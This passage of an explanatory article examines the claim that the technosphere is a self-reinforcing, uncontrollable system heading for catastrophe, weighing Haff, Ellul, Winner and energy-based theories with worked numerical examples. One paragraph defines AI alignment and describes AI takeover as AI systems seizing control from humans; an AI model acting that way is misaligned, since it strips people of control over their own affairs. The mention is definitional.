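# The runaway technosphere as a source of catastrophic risk, and how it compares with risk from AI systems

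## What the technosphere is and what "runaway" means

The technosphere is the worldwide network of machines, buildings, infrastructure and institutions, together with the people who run and depend on them. The American geologist Peter Haff gave the word its present meaning in the 2010s. Some scholars hold that the technosphere is a runaway system, meaning that it feeds its own growth, that nobody can steer it and that it could end in global catastrophe. Other writers see the danger in particular advanced AI systems whose aims differ from those of the people they should serve. Both groups fear that people will lose control of technology, but one can accept either view and reject the other.

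### What belongs to the technosphere

*Technosphere* (Haff, 2023) defines the technosphere as the interlinked network of the world's humans and technological artefacts. Its list of components includes most of the world's people, along with transistors, mobile phones, schools, farm animals, agricultural soils, legal treatises, government bureaucracies, armies, financial systems and nation states. Haff considers these a system in a physical sense, meaning a collection of parts that consumes energy and whose parts move in a mutually organised way.

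A power grid shows why he counts people as part of the technosphere. Its generators and cables would soon stop working without engineers to repair them and customers to pay for them. In Technosphere Magazine's *Taking on the Technosphere*, one contributor describes people as enrolled from birth in supporting such infrastructure, so that they work for it as much as it works for them. When part of the grid fails, people and automatic systems respond at once.

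"Technology" is too narrow a word for the technosphere, since in ordinary use it covers tools and know-how but not repair crews or ministries. "The economy" comes closer, but economists mostly measure the economy in money, while Haff describes the technosphere in terms of matter and energy. A ploughed field belongs to it whether or not anyone sells the crop. "Civilisation" puts human beings and their achievements at the centre, which Haff wanted to avoid. *Delineating the technosphere* (Galbraith, Al Faisal and colleagues, 2025) explains that he preferred "technosphere" to "anthroposphere" because it suggests a detached view of a geological process that has partly swept humans along.

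The boundaries of such a system are blurry, as Haff concedes in *What I mean by a system*, on Duke University's site, where he asks whether air bubbles under the surf still belong to the atmosphere. A more serious complaint is that using one term for the whole system hides who owns the machines and who is harmed by them. Environmental History Now's *Rethinking Incomplete Metaphors for the Earth System* (2026) relays the historian Chris Otter's call to "socialize the technosphere", by which he means studying how technologies affect people's lives differently. Maps of buildings and transport networks by Galbraith and colleagues give him some support, since they show the transport networks heavily concentrated in Europe, eastern North America and east Asia.

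### Where the word comes from

The division of the Earth into spheres goes back to the Austrian geologist Eduard Suess. *Does the Sustainability of the Anthropocene Technosphere Imply an Existential Risk* (Ribeiro Mendes, 2021) credits Suess with coining "lithosphere" for the rock and "hydrosphere" for the water. It says he added "biosphere" in an 1875 book on the Alps, for the thin layer of life where they meet the air. In the early twentieth century, the geochemist Vladimir Vernadsky made the biosphere an object of scientific study. He treated it as the sum of living things, which captures solar energy and uses it to build and maintain order. He also adopted the word "noosphere", the sphere of mind, for the layer of thinking matter that humanity had added. *Differentiating the Concepts of Technosphere, Noosphere, and Global Brain* (Turner, 2021) notes that Vernadsky was writing before anyone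 had found that humans were altering the atmosphere. His noosphere was a hopeful idea, in which free human thought would rebuild the biosphere to suit humanity.

The science writer Wil Lepkowski was apparently the first to use the word "technosphere", writing in 1960 that modern man had become "a goalless, lonely prisoner of his technosphere". In 1968 the Canadian control engineer John Milsum brought the term into systems theory. According to the University of Vienna's *Technosphere* entry, he distinguished the technosphere from the social sphere that human beings form. The biologist Julian Huxley used the word a year later in a reflection on the first moon landing. In 2012 Haff used it for the interconnected technological systems on which modern society depends. Ribeiro Mendes credits him with introducing the concept, which is roughly right for the word's current meaning, although the word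 itself is older.

Milsum excluded people from the technosphere, while Haff included them. Galbraith and colleagues again exclude them, along with institutions, partly to keep human agency independent of the machinery. If people are part of the technosphere, the question of human control becomes whether some parts of a system can direct the whole, and the answer can seem to be "no" before anyone has examined any cases. Excluding people makes it easy to imagine an operator who may not exist. Neither definition can settle whether anyone is in charge, but Haff's suits the runaway argument better because the loops in that argument run through people such as inventors, investors, officials and customers.

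### How much it weighs

The figure most often cited for the technosphere is its estimated mass of 30 trillion tonnes, from *Scale and diversity of the physical technosphere* (2017) by Zalasiewicz, Williams and colleagues. For each kind of land or sea floor that humans have reworked, they multiplied the area by an assumed average thickness of the reworked layer and by the layer's density. Urban areas, for example, cover 3.7 million square kilometres, and a layer two metres thick with a density of 1.5 tonnes per cubic metre gives 11.1 trillion tonnes.

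| Component | Area (million km²) | Assumed thickness | Mass (trillion tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urban areas | 3.7 | 2 m | 11.1 |
| Rural housing | 4.2 | 1 m | 6.3 |
| Pasture | 33.5 | 10 cm | 5.0 |
| Cropland | 16.7 | 15 cm | 3.8 |
| Trawled sea floor | 15.0 | 10 cm | 2.3 |
| Everything else (eroded soil, rural roads, plantations, reservoirs, railways) | 8.7 | 10 cm to 1 m | 1.7 |

The total is more than 50 kilograms for every square metre of the planet, or about 100,000 times the mass of all living humans. But more than a third of it is soil and seabed that people have ploughed, grazed or trawled, and the urban layer includes rubble and made ground as well as standing buildings. Zalasiewicz and colleagues call their numbers highly preliminary. Counting pasture soil to a depth of 20 centimetres instead of 10, for example, would add 5 trillion tonnes.

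Galbraith and colleagues estimate about 1 trillion tonnes because they count only non-living things that people have made and still use, which excludes soils, mine rubble, waste, crops, livestock and people. Roughly half of this mass is buildings and a third is transport infrastructure. Movable things, from lorries to furniture, make up less than 2%, but at some 17 billion tonnes they weigh close to as much as all the live animals on Earth. These numbers are also rough, with an uncertainty of more than a factor of three for most categories. They are consistent with an earlier estimate by Elhacham and colleagues (2020), who found that human-made mass had probably overtaken the dry mass of all living things, about 1.1 trillion tonnes.

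The thirtyfold gap comes almost entirely from differences in definition. The larger figure is useful to a geologist who wants to know how much of the Earth's surface humans have disturbed. The smaller figure is more useful for studying runaway growth because it leaves out material such as pasture soil, which doesn't help make more of itself the way excavators do.

### Positive feedback and doubling time

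Positive feedback is a loop in which an increase in some quantity causes a further increase in it, whether or not the effect is welcome. Roads carry the gravel for new roads, and steelworks supply the steel for new steelworks. Galbraith and colleagues contrast this with a termite mound, which helps termites survive but does not help build the next mound, so the mass of mounds stays tied to the mass of termites. The technosphere's mass has instead grown faster than the human population, rising over the past century from about 18 tonnes per person to about 140.

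Suppose the mass of the technosphere, T, grows at a rate proportional to itself, so that dT/dt = cT. Then T grows exponentially and doubles every ln 2 / c years, or about 0.693 / c. Galbraith and colleagues fitted an exponential curve to the record since 1900 and found c to be 0.036, or 3.6% a year. This gives a doubling time of a little over 19 years, which they round to 20.

Feedback makes a large difference over a lifetime. A stock of 1 trillion tonnes that gained a fixed 36 billion tonnes every year would reach about 3.1 trillion after 58 years. If the yearly gain instead grew in proportion to the stock, the stock would double three times in the same period, reaching 8 trillion tonnes.

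Exponential growth is consistent with this account but doesn't prove it. Population, skills, social organisation and above all fossil fuels also changed after 1900, and Galbraith and colleagues say that the causal share of the existing mass is hard to assess. The growth rate has also changed over time. If the modern rate had always applied, the whole technosphere would have weighed a single tonne some time in the Middle Ages, when the Great Pyramid, at about 6 million tonnes, was already thousands of years old. Average growth before the industrial age must have been below 0.1% a year. Since the rate rose so sharply once, it can presumably fall.

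### Three claims in one word

Calling the technosphere "runaway" means that it reinforces its own growth, that the people in it cannot steer it, and that it is heading for serious harm. Each of these can be true without the others, as examples from household money show. A savings account at compound interest reinforces its own growth, but the owner can empty it and it does no harm. The holder of a fixed annuity cannot change the monthly payment, but the payment does not grow or hurt anyone. A family that spends a fixed 500 pounds a month more than it earns is heading for ruin, but the overspending does not reinforce itself and the family could stop at any time. A debt at compound interest that the borrower has no means of repaying meets all three conditions.

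Writers on the technosphere combine the claims in different ways. Galbraith and colleagues accept self-reinforcing growth but deny that it implies autonomy, because people must still build and maintain everything and social change can raise or lower the growth rate. Lepkowski's image of the prisoner expresses helplessness and doesn't depend on a theory of growth. In *Humans and technology in the Anthropocene* (2014), Haff attributes "quasi-autonomous dynamics" to large-scale technology, by which he means it is largely beyond human control. He is more conditional about catastrophe, warning in his 2023 entry that if harmful side effects keep multiplying, they will eventually exceed people's ability to adapt and the technosphere will lose its coherence.

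Each claim also needs its own kind of evidence. A growth curve is evidence about whether the technosphere reinforces its own growth, but it is almost no evidence about whether people can steer it. For that, one has to look at what happened when people tried to change course, and that record can be hard to interpret. Turner takes the difficulty of cutting fossil-fuel emissions as a sign that the technosphere is autonomous. It may be, but being unable to cut emissions and being unwilling to can look much the same from the outside. A system that grows and that nobody controls might still level off harmlessly, so anyone who predicts catastrophe has to explain what would break and why.

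### Catastrophe, extinction and AI

*Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), edited by Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković, loosely defines such risks as those that could seriously damage human well-being on a global scale. It counts a pandemic that kills 10 million people, even if some region escapes, but not an earthquake that kills 10,000. Existential risks are the extreme case, threatening human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

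Galbraith and colleagues cite estimates that without the technosphere, no more than a few million of the more than 8 billion people now alive could have food, drinking water or shelter. A lasting worldwide breakdown would therefore be a global catastrophe by any definition. It would be an existential one only if the survivors also died out, or if neither they nor their descendants could ever recover. Ribeiro Mendes argues that an unsustainable technosphere is a global catastrophic risk and "ultimately" an existential one, but that second claim depends on one of these further outcomes.

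In the debate about AI, alignment is the match between what an AI system pursues and what the people it should serve want. An AI takeover is a scenario in which one or more AI systems seize control from humans, usually suddenly. Haff says the technosphere also has a purpose, its own survival, but he means a physical tendency that does not imply consciousness or intention.

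## The view that technology governs itself, from Ellul to Haff

Decades before Haff wrote about the technosphere, philosophers and historians argued that technology had slipped out of human control. They drew mostly on how people in industrial societies work, choose and come to want things. Haff cites two of them, Jacques Ellul and Langdon Winner, and says his own contribution is to put part of the argument on a more physical basis. All these writers are mainly concerned with whether people can steer technology, not with whether it is heading for catastrophe.

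### Technique and the megamachine

Ellul (1912–1994) was a French social philosopher and theologian. His best-known book on technology came out in French in 1954 and in English in 1964 (Stingl, 2019). Its subject is "technique", a much wider category than machinery. P2P Foundation's *Technological Society* quotes his definition, which covers all methods, in any field of activity, that people have arrived at by reason and that are the most efficient for their time. A hospital's admissions procedure or an advertising campaign can be technique in this sense, just as a lathe can.

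In *The Technological Society*, Ellul lists self-augmentation as a characteristic of modern technique. Each technical advance builds on earlier ones and makes later ones possible. It also creates problems that people try to solve with more technique. For instance, cars produce traffic jams, so engineers install traffic lights, and later computers to time the lights. This is positive feedback in methods rather than in physical material. Nobody has to intend the whole process, since the engineer who times the lights is only trying to clear a junction.

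Ellul also thought that the choice between methods had become automatic. Once people agree to use the most efficient method, they only have to measure which one it is. *Autonomous Technology* (Winner, 1977) quotes Ellul as reducing the human being to "a device for recording effects and results obtained by various techniques". Suppose a hospital manager compares two sterilising machines by their cost per tray and buys the one with the lower cost. Ellul would say that the manager had not made a choice, because any person or computer with the same figures and criterion would have picked the same machine.

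But efficiency is output divided by input, and someone has to decide what to count as each. The cheaper steriliser may be the less efficient one if the manager also counts burns to the staff. According to Winner, Ellul's answer is that people have stopped asking what should count. They still talk about happiness, liberty and justice, but no longer clearly understand what these would require, so the words don't influence what they build. This is a claim about people's habits, and it could be true of one country or decade and false of another.

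Ellul held that technique advances only by meeting social needs and that people still want, think and decide at every step, although living with technique has corrupted how they do so. The New Atlantis' *Confronting the Technological Society* says it is unjust to call him a doomsayer, given his other writings and spiritual commitments.

The American historian Lewis Mumford thought the trouble began much earlier. In *The Myth of the Machine* (two volumes, 1967 and 1970), he used the word "megamachine" for a large, rigidly organised body of people who work as a single mechanism under central command. His original example was the workforce that built the Egyptian pyramids. Its parts were labourers, overseers and scribes, and it existed thousands of years before the steam engine. He believed modern states had rebuilt it with armies, bureaucracies and nuclear weapons.

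Mumford's megamachine, like Haff's technosphere, has human parts, but it also has a pharaoh who can steer it, at least within limits, even though the labourers hauling stone cannot. Ellul's technique has no such ruler. The difference matters for the runaway claim because most people would feel about as powerless whether a few others were in charge or no one was.

### Winner and reverse adaptation

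The American political theorist Winner brought these writers together and made their complaint more specific. He starts from the ordinary idea of using a tool, in which someone wants a thing done, picks a suitable instrument, uses it and judges the result against the original aim. In a large technical system, hardly anyone completes all these steps. Consumers come in at the end to enjoy a product whose purpose and design they had no part in, and workers look after some component in the middle.

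Under these conditions Winner finds many cases of what he calls reverse adaptation, "the adjustment of human ends to match the character of the available means". In one of his examples, the need to eat becomes a need for a refrigerator, a stove and a convenient supermarket. A refrigerator needs electricity, so a household that wants one also comes to want power stations, cables and a company to run them. Winner remarks that he votes for the whole network of Consolidated Edison, the New York utility, every time he switches on his electric typewriter.

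Measurement can change people's aims in a similar way. According to Winner, American high-school students often spent most of their time practising for the College Board's multiple-choice tests, which could not assess writing. Teachers told the testing organisation that schools would stop valuing writing unless it was required. The sociologist Robert K. Merton, quoted by Mars Hill Audio, describes the same reversal, in which people come to value things they once prized for themselves only as means to something else, and come to value know-how for its own sake.

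Winner's most detailed evidence concerns large organisations, both private firms and public agencies. He describes five ways in which these organisations gain control over the customers, voters and legislators who, in the textbook picture, decide what the organisations should do.

| Outside influence | How the organisation gets control of it |
|---|---|
| The market | It buys its suppliers, dictates prices to smaller firms or signs long-term contracts |
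| Regulation | Railways, oil companies and utilities come to dominate the agencies that regulate them |
| Its original mission | After the moon landings NASA, the US space agency, looks for new projects to keep its team together |
| The public's needs | Advertisers create demand for what the firm is best able to make |
| Public concern | Defence officials announce a "gap" in weapons, or a power company announces a shortage |

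An organisation can use several of these at once. Winner observes that power companies of the time spent millions advertising luxury appliances while warning the public of an energy crisis.

A critic could explain much of this evidence more simply, as powerful people getting their way, with technology only supplying the setting. Utility executives gain from higher electricity sales, and aerospace contractors gain from a new bomber, as do the cities where they build it. The Frailest Thing's *Reframing Technocracy* reports that Winner responds by asking "What governs?" instead of "Who governs?" He is asking whether the same conditions would bind an advanced technological society whoever held office.

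In principle, one could test this by changing who runs the organisation. If NASA kept looking for new missions under every administrator, whatever their politics, that would be evidence that the organisation constrains its leaders. If a new administrator could shut half of it down, the constraint would be weak. Most of Winner's examples are organisations that went on as before, and he does not compare them with a similar list of projects that governments cancelled, though he does say that the patterns are not universal.

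Winner also rejects the idea that the car is driving itself. He says someone is at the wheel, but the relationship between driver and car is no longer as simple as people imagine. The philosopher Alfred Nordmann points out that debates about autonomous vehicles concern who bears responsibility, while Winner's book is about technology diminishing human freedom. "Autonomous" in Winner's title therefore refers to people whose decisions have narrowed to fit the machines they already have, not to machines that make their own decisions.

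### Haff's rules about size

Haff wanted an argument that did not depend on the psychology of industrial societies. His rules are "regulative" in that they limit what a system can do without specifying what it consists of. Haff (2018, *3.3 Regulative and constitutive rules*) says they apply to everything from mobile phones and universities to military alliances and the technosphere. He traces the distinction between regulative and constitutive rules to Immanuel Kant. In his 2014 paper, Haff compares his rules to conservation laws in physics, which rule out some outcomes but do not predict the future of any particular system. He concedes that his rules are less crisp, since they come from qualitative observation rather than precise experiments.

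The argument begins by sorting the world by size relative to a given system, such as a person. Things much smaller than the system, like blood cells and transistors, make up its Stratum I. Things of roughly its own size, like other people, make up Stratum II, and things much larger, like cities and oceans, make up Stratum III. Choosing a scale in this way deliberately leaves out detail, which physicists call coarse graining. An engineer timing traffic lights needs to know about individual cars but not about their wheel bolts, and one studying traffic across a region can work with the density of cars alone.

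According to the rule of inaccessibility, a large system cannot act directly on its much smaller parts. Someone who tries to pick up a single cell of a leaf ends up holding the whole leaf. The technosphere likewise affects individuals only through things of human size, such as phones, police officers and utility bills. Haff thinks this distorts people's view of the world, because the bill is vivid and the system that produced it is hard to picture.

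Under the rule of impotence, most people cannot significantly change the behaviour of a large system of which they are part. One complaint seldom changes a bureaucracy's policy, and one accident closes a motorway only briefly. Haff's physical explanation is that if a system responded strongly to each of its parts, large and essentially random forces would keep disrupting it, and it could no longer function.

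Power grids are his main exception. In 2003 power lines in Ohio sagged into a tree, and the failure spread until 50 million people in the north-eastern United States and south-eastern Canada had no electricity. When the parts of a system are tightly coupled, a small fault can set off a chain of larger ones. Haff argues that such failures must be rare in any system that lasts. He also allows that a few parts can have large effects that help the system work, like a thermostat in a building or a leader in an army.

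The rule of reciprocity combines inaccessibility with impotence. Two systems can interact directly only if they are roughly the same size, so a motorist can handle a car but not the oil industry. Haff says that because most of what people handle every day was designed by people, they come to think that humans designed and control the whole technosphere. He points out that reciprocity implies both inaccessibility and impotence, so the six rules logically reduce to four.

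### What the parts owe the system, and the reverse

Two further rules describe an exchange between people and the technosphere. Under the rule of performance, most parts of a system must do at least some things that support it. People support the technosphere by holding jobs, paying taxes, having children and keeping schools going. Under the rule of provision, the system must give its parts the conditions they need to do that work, as a railway must keep its tracks smooth for the wagons. The technosphere has to supply most people with food, clean water, medicine and tools.

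Haff estimates that about 999 in every 1,000 people owe their existence to technological systems, since perhaps 10 million people were alive before technology developed and the population is now approaching 10 billion. He notes that synthetic fertiliser alone accounts for about 40% of the protein in the world's diet.

The two rules together can produce positive feedback. Smartphones gave people something they wanted and also a chance to write and sell apps, which made the phones more desirable. Haff describes this as technology creating its own niches and then expanding into them. The dependence on fertiliser is an example of lock-in, where past investment and dependence make it very hard to change course. Unlike the feedback between phones and apps, lock-in does not by itself make a technology expand.

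According to Haff, the technosphere resists interference through incentives and constraints. Some constraints are physical, like the flanges that hold a train on its rails or the walls of an office. The office door is open, but fear of losing the job keeps the employee inside for most of the day, as can better pay or enjoyment of the work. People who fail to perform their roles face punishment, such as suspension for a disruptive student or court martial for a deserter. A few hermits do leave, but most people could not get food or water without the technosphere.

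Ordinary human motives are enough to explain all of this. Engineers repaired the grid after the 2003 blackout because it was their job and because millions of people wanted their electricity back. Saying that the system defended itself summarises what those people did and why. The summary is often fair, since none of them needed to think about the survival of the technosphere. However, people can also change incentives. If a government taxes a fuel, engineers with the same motives have a reason to design different power stations.

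Haff later worded the rule of provision more strongly. In 2014 he wrote that the technosphere must provide suitable conditions for people if it is to go on working, and he raised the possibility that it would fail to do so. In the 2023 version, a system acts to ensure that its parts perform, and it may enable, compel, constrain or incentivise them. This is more like a policy than a condition, and it needs more evidence than people's dependence on fertiliser and running water.

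### Requisite variety

The rule of control, the most precise of the six, is that a person cannot control a technological system that has more ways of behaving than the person has. Haff takes it from the British cybernetician W. Ross Ashby, who called it the law of requisite variety. If N different disturbances can upset a system, a controller with M effective ways of responding can keep the system in the desired state only if M is at least N.

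As a small example, suppose a cold store takes in a whole number of units of heat each day, from 0 to 5. The operator knows the day's figure and chooses a setting for the cooling plant, which removes a fixed number of units. Any heat the plant does not remove stays in the store.

| Units the plant can remove | Heat left over if the operator chooses well | Number of different results |
|---|---|---|
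| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5 | Always 0 | 1 |
| 0, 2 or 4 | 0 or 1 | 2 |
| 0 or 3 | 0, 1 or 2 | 3 |
| 0 only | Anything from 0 to 5 | 6 |

With six settings for six possible loads, the operator can get the same result every day, but with three settings at least two different results are unavoidable. Under any one setting, different loads leave different amounts of heat, so only one load can lead to a given result. With M settings, at most M loads can lead to that result, so N possible loads must produce at least N/M different results. Getting the same result every time therefore requires at least as many settings as loads.

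Haff illustrates the rule with a warship. Its machinery is far too complicated for one person to understand, but naval engineers have suppressed as many unwanted behaviours as they could think of and given the captain a short list of controls, so the captain deals with a much simpler system. Nobody designed the technosphere, so nobody gave it similar controls that would let a leader run it. Haff compares it in this respect to the biosphere, which is also complex and leaderless.

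In his 2023 entry, Haff infers from experience that the technosphere is effectively autonomous. It has kept going for years on a global scale although people do not understand its dynamics. This suggests to him that it has more modes of behaviour than its would-be controllers know about or could regulate.

The mathematics is sound, but it is hard to apply to the technosphere because nobody has counted N or M. The number of responses a controller needs also depends on the goal. If the owner of the cold store can tolerate one unit of leftover heat, three settings work as well as six. A government that wants to keep one pollutant out of a river needs responses only to whatever puts that pollutant in the water, not to everything the factories upstream might do.

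People can also control parts of a system without understanding how it works. English law regulated the weight of a loaf from the thirteenth century, long before anyone had a theory of markets. The regulators could not have run the grain trade, but they did not need to. Haff's argument is much better evidence that nobody could manage the technosphere in detail than that nobody can set limits on it.

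### From one person to many

Most of Haff's rules are about individuals. Under his rule of impotence, "most humans" cannot significantly influence large systems, and his rule of control is about what "a human" can do. Yet he draws a conclusion about humanity, that the technosphere has escaped human control. In a conversation with the media philosopher Erich Hörl, Haff accepts that people have authority locally but compares them, on the large scale, to a molecule in a wave. The comparison leaves out that people, unlike molecules, can make agreements with one another.

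Suppose the cold store's main plant can remove 0, 2 or 4 units of heat, and a colleague of the operator has a small fan that can remove 0 or 1. Neither person could keep the leftover heat at zero every day alone. Together they have 3 × 2 = 6 combinations, which remove 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5 units, so they can handle every load. In general, k people with m responses each have up to m to the power k combinations. For ten people with four responses each, that is more than a million.

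Haff's reason for the rule of impotence has a similar gap. He says that a system has to ignore its individual parts because their effects on it are essentially random. This explains why an office can ignore scattered complaints, but it gives no reason to expect the office to survive a general strike, because random pushes mostly cancel out and coordinated ones add up. Suppose 10,000 people each push with one unit of force for or against some policy. If each picks a side by tossing a coin, the net push will typically be about 100 units, the square root of 10,000. If they all agree on a side beforehand, it will be 10,000 units.

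Haff does allow that individuals can sometimes change large systems. He distinguishes leaders who help a system function, such as the head of a company, from adversarial leaders, such as Mohandas Gandhi and Nelson Mandela, who changed large systems by opposing them. He says that an adversarial leader, considered as a part of the system, is malfunctioning. Such leaders succeed when many people have become strongly coupled, so that one person's actions spread as a fault spreads through a power grid. Haff thinks a leader cannot create this coupling on demand, but a widespread pressure such as political repression can create it. He suggests that the stresses of climate change might do the same, and that the technosphere might then begin to limit itself.

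Organised groups also act together in less dramatic ways. Turner (2024), in *Forms of Agency in the Earth System*, notes that sociologists attribute agency to bodies such as the Nature Conservancy, a conservation charity, and suggests that humanity as a whole is beginning to acquire it in relation to the Earth. Because a charity or a ministry divides a problem among many people and keeps records that outlast any of them, it can respond in more ways than its director could alone.

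None of this proves that groups control the technosphere. The million combinations open to ten people help little if the ten disagree about what they want or do not know what the others are doing. Group members also depend on the system for their jobs and food, so they have reasons not to disturb it. And because the technosphere also consists of people and machines in combination, its possible behaviours multiply in the same way as a group's responses, so requisite variety alone doesn't show which side has more.

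Haff's case is strongest where new knowledge is involved. The operator of the cold store has a complete list of possible loads, but nobody has a list of future inventions. Haff holds that the technosphere's behaviour is unpredictable wherever it depends on what people have yet to discover, and a controller cannot prepare a response to something no one has thought of. This is a good reason to doubt that any institution could plan the technosphere's course for a century, but it is a much weaker objection to attempts to stop a known activity with known effects. The success of organised groups in such attempts has to be judged from the historical record rather than deduced from the rules.

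### Survival as a purpose

In later work Haff extends the unconscious purpose of survival that he attributes to the technosphere to every system, and calls this the rule of agency. He restates the other rules in terms of it, so that under the rule of performance, parts act to support the system's intrinsic purpose. In his conversation with Hörl, he says more bluntly that the technosphere is "trying to survive" and does whatever is in its own best interests.

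The 2014 paper already gives the reasoning behind the rule. A system that has lasted much longer than its main components must have been able to find and use good sources of energy, Haff says, because otherwise it would have run down and we would not be discussing it. This is true, but it only describes which systems have survived to be observed. It gives no reason to expect that such a system will keep finding energy, just as ten heads in a row from a coin give no reason to expect an eleventh.

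The same kind of reasoning works in biology because there are many organisms, and those with features that help them survive leave more offspring, so the features spread. There is only one technosphere, and it did not outcompete a population of rivals. It has also existed for only a short time by Haff's own measure, which compares a system's age with the lifetimes of companies, governments and buildings. If the worldwide network took shape around the middle of the twentieth century, many buildings are older than it is.

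The claim that the technosphere's purpose is to survive also risks fitting every outcome. If governments fail to replace coal, one can say that the technosphere defended its energy supply, and if they succeed, that it found a more lasting one. Used this way, "purpose" only restates that the system is still running and does not help anyone judge whether an attempt to close coal plants will work.

Haff's rule assigns the purpose of survival to "every system", which includes a refrigerator. One way to make this idea more meaningful is to require evidence that a system compensates for threats. A refrigerator does this to a small extent, since its thermostat keeps the compressor running for longer if someone leaves the door open. But nothing in it responds when someone pulls out the plug, so it regulates its temperature without acting to preserve itself.

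Deacon and García-Valdecasas set a stricter test in *A thermodynamic basis for teleological causality*. It requires self-organising processes, each of which would run itself down if left alone, to be linked so that each produces conditions that both support and limit the other. Together they then hold back the tendency to run down. A whirlpool draining a bath fails this test because it only hastens its own end. The technosphere passes part of it, since mines supply fuel to power stations and power stations supply electricity to mines, but it is doubtful that either one stops the other from using up the coal.

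One could test Haff's rule on the technosphere itself by comparing how quickly people respond to different kinds of damage. Crews are at work within hours when a power station fails, but a response may take decades when the same station pollutes the air without failing. If, across many cases, people dealt much faster with threats to the system's operation than with equally serious threats to human health, Haff would have been right about something that was not obvious. Even then, the habits of companies and governments might explain the difference without the technosphere as a whole having any purpose.

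Survival also does little to explain growth, because a system could last without growing. Haff argues that while energy reserves are plentiful, a system has more ways to increase its energy use than to hold it steady, so its use will probably rise. This resembles the proposal that systems tend to produce entropy as fast as they can, which would give the technosphere a direction of change as well as the ability to last.

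### The detached view

Critics including Donges and colleagues have called Haff's physical view incompatible with a discussion of sustainable development that starts from humanitarian principles. Haff replies that a detached view makes such principles usable, because attending to physical necessity shows how far they can apply and which of people's goals are achievable.

The reply is good where the necessity is physical. Anyone who wants hospitals everywhere in the world has to find the energy to run them, and a plan that leaves this out helps no one. It is also fair to say that people tend to overrate what is close to them and that a view from further away can correct this. But the claim that people cannot control the technosphere is different, because it depends on rules that Haff himself calls less crisp than the laws of physics, and on the step from individuals to groups. If the claim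 is wrong, a planner who accepts it will give up on achievable goals.

Gaian Systems similarly objects that Haff champions the interests of the technosphere, and holds that a "humane technosphere" is conceivable and may even be achievable. Haff would deny that he is taking sides, but his own advice depends on people being able to steer the technosphere to some degree. As a short-term measure, he suggests a compromise with the technosphere in which people support an overall increase in energy use and, in return, the energy goes to areas such as medicine and removing carbon from the air. Because the technosphere cannot make agreements, in practice people would have to decide together where the energy goes and enforce that decision.

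## The view that energy drives the growth

Writers who look for a physical cause of the technosphere's growth usually point to energy. They claim that civilisation grows because it captures energy and uses part of it to capture more. Early steam engines, for instance, burned coal to pump water out of coal mines, so miners could reach deeper seams and dig coal for more engines.

The energy people use does not disappear, but under the second law of thermodynamics it spreads out and becomes less able to do work. Entropy measures this spreading. Technosphere Magazine's *How the Technosphere Can Make the Earth More Active* explains that man-made objects need free energy, meaning energy that can still do work, to stay active. Nobody disputes this, but the need for energy does not explain what people do with it. The stronger claim is that available energy itself produces growth, so that people's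 choices make little difference.

Haff's figures show how much room for growth there might be. He put world energy use at 17 terawatts (TW), or 17 trillion watts. If everyone consumed at the average rate of the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, the total would be 42 TW, and at the North American rate it would be 68 TW, four times the actual figure. Energy use could rise for decades even if nobody in the rich countries used any more. The figures don't show what would cause the rise, because families wanting goods such as refrigerators would explain it as well as a law of physics would.

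### Maximum entropy production

The principle of maximum entropy production holds that a system with energy flowing through it will settle into the state that produces entropy fastest, provided it has enough freedom to arrange itself in different ways. The rate of entropy production is the heat released per second divided by the temperature in kelvin. A 1,500-watt heater in a room at 300 K produces entropy at 5 watts per kelvin.

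The best-known application is to the climate. Suppose the tropics would be 60 degrees warmer than the poles if no heat moved between them, and each unit of heat flow narrows the gap by 10 degrees. Entropy production is then roughly proportional to the flow multiplied by the remaining gap. This product is 0 with no flow, peaks at 3 × 30 = 90 with three units, and falls back to 0 with six units, when the gap has closed. The principle therefore predicts a flow of three units. *Competition for Survival and the Law of Maximum Entropy Production* (Han, Kataman-Kustwan and Bezryadin, 2026) reports that Garth Paltridge's calculations of this kind came fairly close to the Earth's measured temperatures. It also describes the field as heavily debated, because researchers state the principle in conflicting ways and have few precise experiments to test it.

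Haff cautions that the principle applies to steady states. The climate calculation treats the supply of sunlight as fixed and compares ways of moving the heat. The technosphere is not in a steady state, and its energy supply is not fixed, because people keep finding gas fields and building reactors. Even if the principle is right about the atmosphere, it doesn't imply that human energy use must rise.

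A bolder proposal, the "law" of maximum entropy production, does cover change. It holds that at every moment a system takes whichever available path dissipates energy fastest. Han and colleagues tested this with silver particles suspended in alcohol between two electrodes. When they applied a high voltage, the particles formed chains that conducted electricity and gave off heat. When they wired two such samples side by side, usually only one formed a chain, which lowered the voltage available to the other sample, and that sample produced almost no entropy.

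This fits the proposed law, but ordinary circuit theory also explains why a sample deprived of voltage fails to form a chain. The experiment is more useful for showing how much depends on which system's entropy one counts. An example is a 10-volt supply connected to a fixed 1-ohm resistor in series with a chain whose resistance falls as it grows.

| Resistance of the chain | Heat in the chain | Heat in the whole circuit |
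|---|---|---|
| 9 ohms | 9 watts | 10 watts |
| 1 ohm | 25 watts | 50 watts |
| 0.25 ohms | 16 watts | 80 watts |

The heat in the chain peaks at 25 watts, when the whole circuit produces 50 watts, half its maximum of 100. After that, the chain's heat falls while the total keeps rising. Likewise, a "law" that the technosphere maximises entropy production could mean that its own energy use will peak or that it will keep rising, depending on where one draws the boundary.

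Han and colleagues suggest that the law might also drive civilisations to harness ever more energy, but the behaviour of silver in a vial is not evidence for that. Moroz and Chong (2026), in *Acceleration of Energy Dissipation by Biological Systems*, go further and assert that the laws of physics make life inevitable, with technological society as a later step in the same process. Their preprint describes a sequence of stages but does not test it. They treat exponential growth in economic statistics as proof, although almost any theory of growth would predict the same curve.

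Jenkins (2005), in *Thermodynamics and economics*, had applied the idea to economies more carefully, with constraints that include the available technology and the nature of political control. This version is more plausible, but it gives up most of the claim that energy drives the growth. If a government can be one of the constraints, the principle is compatible with both a country that closes its coal mines and one that opens more.

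The ecologist Howard Odum proposed a related "maximum power principle", which holds that the designs that prevail take in the most power and use it to reinforce their own production. *Growth of the Technosphere*, on an Oregon State University blog, calls this principle the most general driver of the technosphere's growth, given large fossil-fuel reserves and selection that rewards growth. The second condition involves competition between firms and states, which needs its own evidence.

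### Garrett's constant ratio

In *Are there basic physical constraints on future anthropogenic emissions of carbon dioxide?*, the atmospheric scientist Timothy Garrett (2009) treats civilisation as a heat engine that works on itself. He compares it to a child, who uses the energy in food to grow and can then eat more. Civilisation similarly uses energy to build cities and roads and to grow its population, which lets it consume more energy. This claim can be checked against figures.

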